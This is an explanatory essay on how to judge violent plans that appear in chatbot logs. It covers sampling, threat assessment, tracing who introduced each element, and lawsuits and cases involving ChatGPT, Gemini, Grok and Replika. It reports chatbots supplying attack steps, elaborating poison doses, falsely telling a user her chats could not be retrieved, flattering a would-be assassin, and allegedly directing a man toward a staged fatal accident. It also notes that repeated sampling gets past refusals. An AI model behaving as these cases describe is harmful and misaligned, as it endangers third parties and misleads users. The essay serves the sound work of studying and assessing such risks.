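# What harmful plans written by language models show about intent and capability

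## What is being judged when a language model writes a harmful plan

A large language model is a program that continues text, producing a reply to a request one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Some people ask them for plans to hurt other people. Developers train the models to refuse, but the training does not always work. When a plan turns up in a log, someone has to decide what it means, and that decision can lead to a closed account, a police visit, a prosecution or a change to the model.

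In an invented case, a user writes that he lost his job at a warehouse last month and asks for a plan to attack the building. The model replies with a page of numbered steps covering when to go, how to get in and what to do once inside, and ends by offering more detail. The user types "thanks" and logs off.

A reader can conclude little more than that someone with access to the account typed the request and that this model, on this occasion, produced the steps. The user may intend to carry out the plan, or may be imagining a revenge they would never take, drafting a thriller, or checking for the model's developer whether it refuses. The warehouse may not exist, and the steps may be sound or may be neatly presented nonsense. The offer of more detail is weak evidence of eagerness, because chatbots also end replies about harmless subjects such as cooking that way.

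### How the text came about

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in all the text in front of it and assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If c stands for everything the model had in front of it when the reply began, the probability of a reply made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ is

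P(t₁ … tₙ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each token a language model samples depends on the ones before it, so chance in the first few words can determine what kind of reply it writes. A reply will usually become a refusal if it opens with an apology, or a story if it opens with a short story's title.

Training sets the initial probabilities of a model's replies. The model first learns to predict a vast body of human writing, including crime novels, court reports and military history, and can then imitate all of them. Its developer trains it further to give the replies the developer wants, including refusals of dangerous requests. This makes a harmful plan less probable without necessarily bringing the probability to zero. When the model is used, the probabilities shift again in response to the developer's written instructions, which the user normally does not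 see, and the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The same question can therefore get a different reply at the start of a new chat than after two hours of collaborative fiction.

The reply can also vary by chance when nothing else changes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a given prompt leads to a refusal 90 times in 100, a story 7 times and a plan 3 times. Someone who sends it once will probably see a refusal. Someone who sends it 50 times has a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one plan (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), and can save that one and delete the rest. The saved transcript looks the same as one from a person who got the plan on the first attempt, so a reader can't tell from it how many attempts were made. Developers can turn the randomness down so that the model nearly always picks the most likely token, but a small change in the wording of the prompt may still change the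 kind of reply.

### Intent, preparation and capability

Three words do most of the work in judging such a text, and everyday speech runs them together.

Intent is a commitment to bring about an outcome, which is more than imagining it or wishing for it. Many people wish their former employer ill without deciding to do anything about it. Preparation means taking steps in the world towards the act, such as getting a weapon or visiting the site. Asking a chatbot for a plan is harder to classify. It is an act and may be the start of preparation, but it takes a few seconds and changes nothing outside the conversation. Where it falls among the stages from idea to attack depends on the circumstances. Capability is the knowledge, means and access that a person needs to carry out a plan. The warehouse user now has a page of purported knowledge, but it gives him no means and no access he didn't already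 have.

Security analysts have a rule that a threat needs both intent and capability. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, a blog post from Imperial College London, traces it to a 1958 article by J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Because the terms multiply, the perceived threat falls to zero if either of them does. Singer was writing about disarmament in the Cold War and concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat instead ended when the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent.

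Singer's formula describes what an observer believes, based on estimates that can be wrong, but analysts who repeat it tend to drop the words "perception" and "estimated". The multiplication should not be taken literally either, since neither term has a unit. The product might be the same for a calm man with a gun cabinet and a furious man with nothing, but they call for quite different responses.

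The rule is useful mainly because it keeps people from inferring intent from capability, or capability from intent. A demolition engineer could bring down a building, but nobody supposes that he is about to, and a person can be committed to an attack with no idea how to mount it. States infer intent from capability often enough that international relations has a name for the result, the security dilemma. One state arms to defend itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are defensive or offensive and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Intent and capability can still influence each other over time. A committed person may acquire the means to attack, which is why preparation is such valuable evidence. Buying a weapon adds to capability and, depending on the circumstances, is also evidence of intent.

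A harmful plan written by a model may show neither intent nor capability in the person who requested it. Someone with no intent to cause harm can type the request, and the plan's detail may come entirely from the model. Readers may still infer both, because the request sounds like intent and the detail looks like capability.

Protective agencies faced the question of intent long before chatbots existed. *Threat Assessment* (Borum, Fein and colleagues, 1999) describes the method that the US Secret Service developed for guarding the president and other leaders, and distinguishes people who *make* threats from people who *pose* them. The Secret Service investigates thousands of cases in which someone has threatened a person under its protection, and its files suggest that very few of those who made the threats ever tried to do harm. None of the 43 people who had attacked a public figure in the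 United States in the preceding fifty years had sent a threat directly to the target.

Those figures concern threats against prominent people. A private conversation with a chatbot is more like a diary, because the target never sees it, and Borum and colleagues do count diary notes about attacking a specific target as a behaviour of concern. Still, the finding is evidence against treating violent words as either a necessary or a sufficient sign that a user poses a threat.

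### Four questions and the people who must answer them

The warehouse transcript raises four questions:

- Does the user intend to carry out an attack?
- Could the user carry it out?
- How much can the model contribute to such an act, by advising a person or by acting through tools?
- Does the model have a harmful aim of its own?

The answers can combine in almost any way. For example, a tester who intends no harm can get a workable plan from a strong model, while a weak model may give a useless plan to someone who does intend harm. In the warehouse case, before attributing a harmful aim to the model, one would have to rule out the simpler explanation that it wrote the plan because the user asked for one. The question of the model's aim is harder to dismiss when a plan appears with little prompting or keeps appearing. Even then, people disagree about what would count as a model intending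 anything.

Different people face these questions, and they pay differently for getting them wrong.

The first person to judge a conversation is usually a reviewer at an AI company, after an automated system has flagged it. According to her arrest report, a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary wrote in September 2026 that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office, and early the next morning that she had a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them and called the police, and deputies detained her at home without incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). Anthropic has not confirmed the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

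Her messages are almost the reverse of the warehouse exchange, because they state an intent and claim a means but contain no plan. The charge does not establish whether she meant them. If she did not, the referral (a report about a user from an AI company to the police) led to her arrest and a felony case against her over a diary entry.

The opposite error can lead to deaths. In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account whose owner had used ChatGPT to discuss "scenarios involving gun violence". Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it decided not to. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people, two at home and six at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the killer had a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooter's name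 was known. The province has since sued OpenAI, and in CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) the province's departing attorney general urges the incoming government to continue the suit.

What happened in February does not by itself show that the closed account made it predictable in June. Most people who discuss violent scenarios with a chatbot kill nobody, and the reviewers had to decide without knowing what would happen. The case does show that the two possible mistakes have unequal consequences for the company. A needless referral mostly hurts the user, while a missed one hurts strangers and then brings a lawsuit, so a company has some reason to report more than it should.

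Threat assessors, who work for police forces, schools and employers, then take over the case. They have to judge the user's intent and capability, and unlike a reviewer, they can usually talk to the person and the people around him. Their errors have been documented for longer. In Oregon, a sixteen-year-old boy on the autism spectrum dropped out of school after he was assessed for a supposed threat that turned out to be a misunderstanding. In California, staff at Taft Union High School had assessed a student before he shot a classmate in 2013, and in the later civil case the school's side bore 54 percent of the fault.

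A criminal court decides the narrower question of whether the user committed a particular offence. The Florida charge concerns a written threat, so a court could in principle convict without deciding whether an attack was coming. Criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because it treats wrongly convicting someone, perhaps for a fantasy, as worse than wrongly acquitting someone who may have been moving towards an attack. Company reviewers do not apply that standard, and it is not obvious that they should.

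Model evaluators, who test systems for a developer, a government institute or an independent group, try to answer the questions about the model. The person who typed the prompt hardly matters to them, since they often typed it themselves. If they overrate a model's capability, its developer may hold back a useful product or make it refuse requests from novelists and historians, while underrating it may lead the developer to release something that helps people do serious harm. Evaluators can also misjudge a model's intent. They may mistake one lurid reply, produced by chance in sampling, for a settled aim and waste effort on it, or they may dismiss a real pattern as chance and leave a dangerous system in use, possibly with access to tools.

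### Threat assessment and risk assessment

Two professional practices deal with the danger a person poses, and people outside the field confuse them. *A directory of threat assessment models* defines threat assessment as using warning behaviours to identify a possible threat of targeted violence, judging how serious it is and working to contain it. Targeted violence is violence against someone or something the attacker chose beforehand, and a warning behaviour is a recent change in conduct that research links to such violence. Violence risk assessment estimates a person's general tendency to be violent. According to Palo Alto University, this estimate covers how likely violence is, how often and how soon it might occur, and in what context the risk rises or falls.

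Risk assessment developed around decisions on parole, bail and hospital discharge, and its researchers have mostly studied convicted offenders and people with mental disorders. According to Borum and colleagues, statistical formulas do at least as well as clinicians' judgement on those groups. They doubt that the formulas will work for school shootings or assassinations, because such attacks are so rare that predicting them with high accuracy is nearly mathematically impossible, and because the attackers may be nothing like the people studied. Someone still has to look into each case, such as a worker's threat to kill a supervisor, even though few workers ever carry out such a killing.

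Threat assessors using the Secret Service method therefore look for recent behaviour that suggests a person is moving towards violence against a particular target. They use no profile of the typical attacker, and they do not wait for an explicit threat. A risk assessor would want to know about the warehouse user's history of violence, his drinking and his past treatment, to estimate how likely he is to hurt anyone over the coming years. A threat assessor would want to know whether he has been back to the building, whether he has got hold of a weapon and what he has told his friends.

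The two practices differ less sharply than that suggests. By 1999 risk assessors had already stopped treating dangerousness as a fixed trait and begun treating it as something that varies with circumstances, and "how soon" is a question for both practices. Borum and colleagues also describe a method that three of the four worked with at the Secret Service, and they report no trial in which it outperformed another method. But the method addresses the question that a reviewer of a flagged conversation faces, because the reviewer rarely knows the user's history and is looking at something that happened this week.

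A chat log also holds little of the evidence the method requires. Borum and colleagues want facts in at least five areas: what brought the person to attention, the person's background and present situation, any attack-related behaviour, the motive, and the choice of target. The log shows what brought the user to attention. It may contain hints about the other areas, but only in the user's own account, and Borum and colleagues advise assessors to compare what a person says with what he does and with what others know of him. They also advise checking the credibility of whoever raised the alarm, which here was an automated filter responding to a conversation written mostly by the model.

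## Working out who contributed which part of the plan

The model usually writes most of a flagged conversation, so a reviewer has to find out who introduced each part of the plan before judging the user. The work is tedious but largely mechanical, and it goes best before anyone has formed a view of what the user wants.

### Getting the whole record

The passage that triggers a filter is often the latest and fullest version of a plan. The model may be repeating something the user wrote earlier or something it made up itself, so the reviewer needs to read the conversation from the first message to tell which.

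Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. He had posted hours of videos showing his chats with ChatGPT, which agreed that people were conspiring against him. According to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, the public chats contain no talk of him killing himself or his mother, and his mother's estate says OpenAI has declined to provide the full history. Viewers can see the model endorse a delusion, but they cannot tell whether he or the model ever mentioned violence, or who did so first.

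The reviewer also needs the developer's instructions, the exact version of the model, anything the system stored from earlier chats and any instructions the user had saved. A threatening phrase that seems to originate with the model may have come from those instructions or earlier chats.

Next comes authenticity. Anyone can crop or edit a screenshot, and a saved reply may be the worst of many attempts. The best check is to compare the transcript with the company's own copy, including timestamps, deleted messages and discarded replies. (Whether a court would admit that copy is a separate matter.)

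Asking the chatbot who said what does not help, because its answer is just more generated text. A version of this problem has come up in a Delaware court, where the commentator Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements that its AI made about him. Part of his evidence that the statements spread is a Google model's own claim to have given them to 2,843,917 users. Google objects that Starbuck accuses the model of routinely misrepresenting the truth about him but asks the court to believe it on this point. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that the judge let the case go forward without finding the number reliable, because Delaware law at that stage requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable. A chatbot normally has no access to other people's conversations, and such an exact figure is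 not evidence that it looked anything up.

### Marking up a transcript

Once the record is sound, the reviewer marks five elements of the plan in it: target, motive, means, place and time. For each element, the reviewer notes who mentioned it first and who only added detail. The reviewer also notes separately whether the user adopted anything the model mentioned first, by correcting it, repeating it in his own words or acting on it.

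Here is an invented conversation of ten turns, a longer version of the warehouse case.

| Turn | Writer | Content in summary | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | The warehouse dismissed him last month, and he blames a supervisor, whom he names | Grievance; the supervisor |
| 2 | Model | Sympathises and remarks that he must want to get even | Revenge as a motive |
| 3 | User | Would like the man to be scared for once | Wish to frighten |
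| 4 | Model | Offers to set out how a confrontation at the warehouse could go | The idea of a plan; the place |
| 5 | User | Tells it to go on | Nothing |
| 6 | Model | Describes an armed attack on everyone working the night shift | Weapon; hour; more victims |
| 7 | User | Points out that the supervisor works nights only on Fridays | The day |
| 8 | Model | Moves the attack to a Friday and adds a part about getting away | Escape |
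| 9 | User | Asks for the whole thing as a list | Nothing |
| 10 | Model | Produces the list under the heading "Your plan" | Nothing |

A filter would probably flag turn 10, which contains the whole plan. Read alone, it looks like a dismissed worker's plan to attack a night shift, and even the heading identifies the plan as his.

In his five messages, the user mentioned a dismissal, named a supervisor, said he wanted to see him scared, asked the model twice to continue and gave a fact about the rota. He never said he wanted to kill anyone. The model added the weapon, the escape, the other victims and the idea of attacking the building.

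Turn 7 should still concern the reviewer. The user supplied the supervisor's shifts, which the model had no access to, to correct a plan in which they mattered. He may have done so for realism while playing along with a grim story, or he may have begun to take the plan seriously. The reviewer would learn more by finding out why he wrote turn 7 than by rereading turn 10.

Striking out the model's words can also mislead, because the user read the model's suggestion of a weapon in turn 6 and asked for more. If he buys that weapon the next morning, it makes little difference to the supervisor that the model thought of it first.

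### Running the prompts again

The table shows the order in which parts of the plan appeared, which is weak evidence of cause. The model mentioned a weapon first, but the user's wish to frighten someone may have made it very likely that the model would do so. A reviewer with access to the same model can test this by having it answer again many times from an earlier point in the conversation.

In the invented case, the reviewer would load the original settings and turns 1 to 5, then sample turn 6 perhaps 200 times and count the replies that include a weapon. The model's earlier replies have to stay as they were, because the user was responding to them. His "go on" would make no sense after a refusal. The reviewer then rewrites one of the user's messages, for instance so that he wants the supervisor to be sorry instead of scared, and takes another 200 samples. The difference estimates how much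 that message contributed:

effect of the message = P(element | original message) − P(element | rewritten message)

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a weapon appears in 150 of 200 replies to the original message and in 20 of 200 replies to the rewritten version. The effect is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, so the user's wording made a weapon much more likely even though he never mentioned one. Suppose also that the attack on the whole shift appears in 4 of 200 replies to each version. The effect is then zero, and the most alarming part of the plan was a rare result of random sampling that the user's wording did not make more likely.

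If an element of a plan never appears in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After 200 runs without it, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, a figure quoted in The New Republic, and at that volume even much rarer replies reach many people. A reviewer who cannot reproduce a reply has reason to recheck the record, but has not shown that someone forged it.

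Model evaluators also use resampling to test whether a model has aims of its own, but that test requires other prompts and controls. Here, resampling estimates only what this model tends to add to this conversation.

Often the check is impossible because the model may no longer be available. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, months before the lawsuit. Outsiders cannot rerun the chats in that case, though OpenAI might be able to if it has kept the model.

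Memory features can also make a conversation hard to reproduce. Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that ChatGPT used its memory feature to build a profile of the killer over months, and a new account given the same prompts would lack any such profile. One Gemini feature lets Google's model respond to emotion in a speaker's voice, so a transcript of a spoken conversation leaves out part of what the model responded to. A rerun without the original settings may also test a system noticeably different from the one the user had.

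### A user who leads

Grok's posts about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political commentator, are a fairly clear case of users proposing a harmful act and a model supplying the details. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where anyone can publicly ask it questions. In July 2025, users asked it how to break into Stancil's home and assault him, and it replied with steps.

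The users chose the target and the crime, which also determined the place, and Grok supplied the method and timing. The plan's detail is therefore poor evidence that any of the users had worked out how to attack Stancil. They asked in public, where he could read the answer, which suggests that they wanted to frighten him or amuse an audience. That is also harmful, but in a different way from preparing a break-in.

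The developer, xAI, also contributed. It later blamed Grok's behavior that week on an update that had restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Someone who saw only the posts would have attributed all of Grok's tone to the model.

### Models said to have led

Two American lawsuits allege that the model led the planning. The plaintiffs want a court to hold a company responsible, while the companies have reason to stress what the user did. No court has decided which side is right.

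The North Carolina case is the more mixed of the two. In November 2026 James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife try to poison him the year before. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* reports his claim that ChatGPT "invented new reasons" for her to fear him and supplied the details of the attempt. In *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, Berg (2026) summarises the suit's allegation that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions and then crafted a "personalized plan".

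The complaint's own account is less one-sided. According to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*, the wife brought up one of the poisons herself. She said she was asking about it to protect herself, because her husband might try to give it to her. Screenshots in the complaint allegedly contain replies about how much of it could kill someone and how a poisoner might hide it. When she appeared to ask whether an autopsy would find it, ChatGPT replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

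If the screenshots are genuine, she introduced at least one of the means, and the model elaborated it at length. It is harder to tell how much each contributed to the motive. The couple were already discussing divorce when she began complaining to ChatGPT about the marriage. Only the full sequence of messages could show whether the model then gave her new fears or repeated her own in stronger words, and the people who wrote the complaint chose the screenshots.

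The suit describes hundreds of conversations in the summer and autumn of 2025, but Gates fell violently ill on 10 July, so a reviewer would also need to establish whether each exchange came before or after that date. An exchange from August might bear on a later attempt, but it cannot have contributed to the July illness.

The evidence outside the chats is a handwritten note that Gates says he found that September. He alleges that his wife wrote it and that it lists substances and doses, along with reminders to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT. If so, she had adopted part of what she read, regardless of who first suggested it. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police. ChatGPT allegedly told her that neither OpenAI nor a court could retrieve her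 chats, which Tom's Guide notes is untrue.

The case of Jonathan Gavalas comes closer to a model writing the whole plot. Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, killed himself in October 2025 after about two months of intense conversation with Gemini, and his father is suing Google. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, the family says that once he began using Gemini's voice mode, it took on a persona he "had never requested or initiated". It called him its husband and told him it was conscious.

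The suit alleges that Gemini then sent him on missions to free it or find it a body, and that on 29 September it directed him to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* quotes the complaint, which alleges that he was to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. He drove there with knives, but no truck came.

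On this account, Gemini supplied the target, place, time and reason for the attack, while Gavalas made the journey and supplied the knives. The family's lawyer adds that the addresses were real, and that Gavalas might have realized the story was fantasy if one of the buildings hadn't existed.

Other parts of the record complicate the claim that Gemini led throughout. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026), which draws on transcripts reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, reports that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia and talked with it about whether AI could be sentient. Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the scenario resumed. Gulf News' *‘My Love, My King’* says that he repeatedly steered it back into the story and that it often followed. *When A.I. Helps Kill*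 describes Google's motion to dismiss the suit, which no judge had ruled on when Beck wrote the article. Google says that when Gemini once tried to stop out of concern for Gavalas's safety, he replied that it had misinterpreted him.

Google's representative called the conversation fantasy role-playing, according to the Miami Herald. But the suit cites an exchange in which Gavalas asked whether this was a role-playing experience and Gemini answered "No". The transcripts may well contain both the denial and the reminders, at different points among more than 4,700 messages. The important details are which came last before he drove to the airport and what he wrote in between.

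Gavalas may have kept the story going while Gemini invented nearly everything in it. The markup can record both by noting who introduced each element and who restarted the fiction after each break. An evaluator could also test these breaks by rerunning the conversation from just after one of Gemini's reminders, replacing Gavalas's next message with a neutral one, and counting how often Gemini returned to the missions by itself. The result would support the family's account if Gemini returned often and Google's if it rarely did.

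### A user and a companion who encourage each other

Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. Before the break-in, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. *You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes Chail's fantasy that Sarai was an angel and he was an avenging Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

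The chronology suggests that a chatbot did not initiate Chail's radicalisation, although The New Republic cites his case, along with that of Gavalas, as evidence that chatbots can do so. Chail created the chatbot Sarai in the month of the break-in, after he had applied for jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family. The sentencing judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, found that Chail had homicidal thoughts and acted on them before he became psychotic.

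In the markup, Chail introduced the target and the means, and Sarai's praise elaborated the motive. The praise may still have mattered a good deal, because a person who already has an aim can waver, and Sarai encouraged him when a friend might have called the police. We can't tell from the messages alone how close he was to giving up.

### People behind machine speech

Text that appears to come from a machine is sometimes written by a person. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act over many steps. People were only supposed to watch. Within days, screenshots of posts calling for human extinction were circulating elsewhere, and some readers took them for the agents' own opinion.

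Every agent on Moltbook had an owner who could write its standing instructions and tell it what to post. For a time, a flaw in the site's database also let outsiders post under an agent's name. Readers see the finished post but none of the prompts behind it, as if they were reading turn 10 of a conversation without the first nine.

Without those prompts, investigators can't count how many posts people wrote or steered, so they have to infer it from traces such as timing. Agents that wake on a schedule tend to post at regular intervals, and a prompt from the owner breaks that pattern. But an owner can also tell an agent once to talk like a villain and then leave it alone, and it will post threats on schedule for weeks. Regular timing is evidence that nobody prompted a particular post, but it doesn't show whether a person chose the agent's character. Investigators need the agent's instructions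 before they can use an extinction post to support a claim about the model's own aims.

### Can intent form inside the conversation?

The markup assumes that an aim can be traced to somebody, which some terrorism researchers think encourages investigators to look in the wrong place. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that analysts treat a chatbot as an instrument used by someone with an existing intent. He proposes also treating it as an environment that can shape grievance and intent without an extremist directing the process. If he is right, an investigator who looks only for intent that predates the chats would clear someone who formed it during them.

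Varga suggests several ways this could happen. Training pushes models towards agreeing with users, so they do little to challenge a grievance. People grow attached to systems that talk to them. Each session starts where the last one stopped, so a person may not notice how far his views have shifted. And because the model repeats his own language back to him, the resulting beliefs feel like his own. If this last suggestion is right, a user may sincerely claim as his own an idea that the model introduced, and the log will be better evidence of where it came from than his own account.

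The evidence for the whole process is thin. Varga says that he developed the framework himself and that parts of it extend established ideas to a new setting. He concedes that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway. He also says that AI was mainly an instrument in several of his examples, including a vehicle bombing in Las Vegas and a school stabbing in Finland. He thinks Tumbler Ridge best illustrates AI as an environment, but his account of that case relies on allegations in lawsuits. He also developed a product that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalisation, which gives him an interest in the answer.

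All his cases also ended in violence or attempted violence. Because they leave out people who had similar conversations and did nothing violent, they cannot show that the conversations made anyone more likely to attempt violence.

Allen argues more cautiously that a chatbot reflects and compounds vulnerabilities a person already has. He compares it with *Taxi Driver*, the film that obsessed the man who shot Ronald Reagan. He thinks a chatbot is far more likely than a film to contribute to violence, because it responds and adapts, but he still expects such cases to be exceedingly rare. Writing in December 2025, he counted only two potential cases with a political side. One was Chail. The other was a French seventeen-year-old, arrested over a foiled jihadist attack, who claimed that ChatGPT had partly radicalised him, though as a defendant he had an obvious motive for saying so.

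Of the cases here, Gavalas supports Varga best. His father knew of no mental illness, and the family says the idea of attacking anyone came from Gemini. But this is one case, known mainly through a complaint, and Gavalas was estranged from his wife at the time. Proper evidence would require dated signs of what people wanted before they began talking to a chatbot, and a comparison group who talked to one as much and about the same things. Varga calls for research that follows people over time instead of working back from attacks.

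A reviewer can judge intent without waiting for that research. Intent is a commitment, and a person can commit to an idea that somebody else had first. The reviewer should therefore judge the user's commitment as of their latest message and record the origin of each element as a separate finding. Origin matters a great deal to a court dividing the blame and to a developer repairing the model. It would have mattered much less to a hypothetical victim, such as a truck driver near Miami airport on 29 September 2025.

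## Telling ideation from planning and preparation

After identifying which parts of a plan the user contributed, the reviewer judges how far the user has gone towards violence. Ideation is thinking or talking about violence without working out how to do it. Operational planning is working out the target, means, place and time of an act the person intends to commit. Preparation, unlike the other two, involves taking real-world steps towards the act.

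Chatbots make ideation harder to tell from planning, because an idle question can produce a page as detailed as a planner's notes. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the user is ideating or planning from what the user asked, added and did. Threat assessors developed most of the signs for this from letters, diaries and overheard remarks.

### Threats made and threats posed

In 1995, Robert Fein, Bryan Vossekuil and a colleague introduced the distinction between making a threat and posing one. Fein and Vossekuil had studied assassins for the Secret Service. In *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, Meloy and O'Toole (2011) describe whether someone poses a threat as a judgement that an assessor reaches from all the warning signs in a case. The assessor should also give an opinion on who the target is and how likely, severe and imminent the violence is.

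The finding that attackers of American public figures sent their targets no threats is similar to one from western Europe, where none of 24 attacks on politicians followed a known direct threat to the target. But of 83 American subjects who had attacked a public figure or come close to it, 63 percent had made some kind of threat about the target, usually to family, friends or colleagues.

Direct threats matter more when the two people know each other well. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* (Rumpf, Horn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 publications on people who killed or tried to kill a partner. In 33 of those publications, 20 to 74 percent of perpetrators had threatened to kill the victim or revealed that they meant to. A reviewer who expected attackers to behave like assassins would underrate a user's threat against his wife.

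Guidelines widely used in schools in the United States sort pupils' threats by whether the intent lasts. A transient threat is a joke or an outburst with no lasting intent, and the pupil can usually resolve it by explaining and apologising. A substantive threat expresses an intent that lasts beyond the moment. Staff look for a specific plan, repetition over time, a weapon or an attempt to recruit others, and if they are still unsure, they treat the threat as substantive.

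That sorting depends on somebody talking to the pupil, which a company reviewer normally cannot do, but the reviewer can see when each message was sent. A user who writes one furious message and spends the next three weeks on coursework looks different from one who writes about the same supervisor every few nights. Silence is weaker evidence that the user has dropped the idea than it seems, because the user may have just stopped writing about it, opened another account or started using another chatbot.

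Violent fantasy alone is a weak predictor of who will act. In 1966 Charles Whitman, a student at the University of Texas, told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up the campus tower with a rifle and shooting people. Five months later he did it and killed 14. The psychiatrist defended himself by saying that other students often made similar references to violence, which may well have been true. Whitman did name a real place and a weapon, and he said in the same session that he had twice beaten his wife. We don't know how many other students gave such details, though Whitman's look decisive in hindsight.

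### The path to violence

Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston divide the approach to an attack into six stages, which they set out for police officers in Police Chief Magazine's *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*:

1. Grievance: the person feels wronged.
2. Ideation: he comes to think that only violence will resolve it.
3. Research and planning: he explores how to carry out the assault.
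4. Preparation: he puts together what the plan needs.
5. Breach: he gets past the target's security.
6. Attack.

The dismissed warehouse worker in the invented conversation has a grievance. His wish to see the supervisor scared is ideation at most, and his remark about the Friday shifts could be the start of planning. Nothing in the log is preparation. The model's list covers a weapon, a time and an escape, but it can't move him to a later stage unless he adopts it.

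Calhoun and Weston say that conduct typical of the later stages does not prove violent intent. Most of it is legal, and they would have police investigate it because of its context. They write that practice at a shooting range may mean nothing, but takes on a different meaning when the person also holds a deep grudge against someone. They add that firing at a bullseye is quite different from firing at that person's photograph.

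Investigators drew the path by looking back from attacks, and almost by definition, any planned attack passes through most of these stages. A reviewer therefore can't use the path to estimate how many people get as far as research and stop there. People also don't move through the stages at a fixed pace. Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, planned for about six months but first visited the building minutes before he attacked it. According to Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, he stayed away because he feared that somebody might be tracking cars near likely targets. He studied the synagogue online instead, including when it was busiest, and the few people who knew him were unaware of his plans.

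Someone in Bowers's position today might ask a chatbot those questions, and the company that runs it would then have a record of a stage that outsiders used to miss. This is also the stage that innocent behavior most often resembles, since many people want to know when a building is busy for ordinary reasons.

### Eight warning behaviours

The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed eight warning behaviours in 2012. "Pathway" behaviour covers the path to violence from research onwards, and the other seven are signs that are not steps on that path, such as desperation or a growing obsession.

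Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, tested how strongly the eight warning behaviours are associated with violence after a threat. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to recruit adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened somebody with violence between 2015 and 2020. They excluded anyone whose threat came in the same incident as the violence, such as a robber threatening his victim. Of the 257 people in the final sample, 133 reported later committing or attempting a violent act, and 124 reported none. The table shows how many people in each group reported each behaviour.

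| Behaviour | Meaning | Violent (of 133) | Not violent (of 124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 91 (68%) | 23 (19%) |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause | 89 (67%) | 38 (31%) |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as like earlier attackers | 82 (62%) | 20 (16%) |
| Novel aggression | A first violent act, separate from the plan, often to test oneself | 83 (62%) | 19 (15%) |
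| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | 86 (65%) | 21 (17%) |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm | 81 (61%) | 17 (14%) |
| Last resort | Growing desperation, with violence as the only way out | 81 (61%) | 23 (19%) |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target | 111 (83%) | 91 (73%) |

Pathway behaviour was 3.7 times as common in the violent group, and leakage 4.4 times. Direct threats were nearly as common in one group as the other, which is to be expected because everyone in the sample had made threats. When Almond and colleagues put all eight behaviours into one statistical model, only three reliably predicted violence. Pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression each multiplied the odds by about three or four. Leakage added nothing reliable beyond those three, because the people who reported it tended to report them too.

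Violent respondents reported 5.3 of the behaviours on average, and those who never became violent still reported 2.1. Almond and colleagues found no particular combination of behaviours that distinguished the violent respondents.

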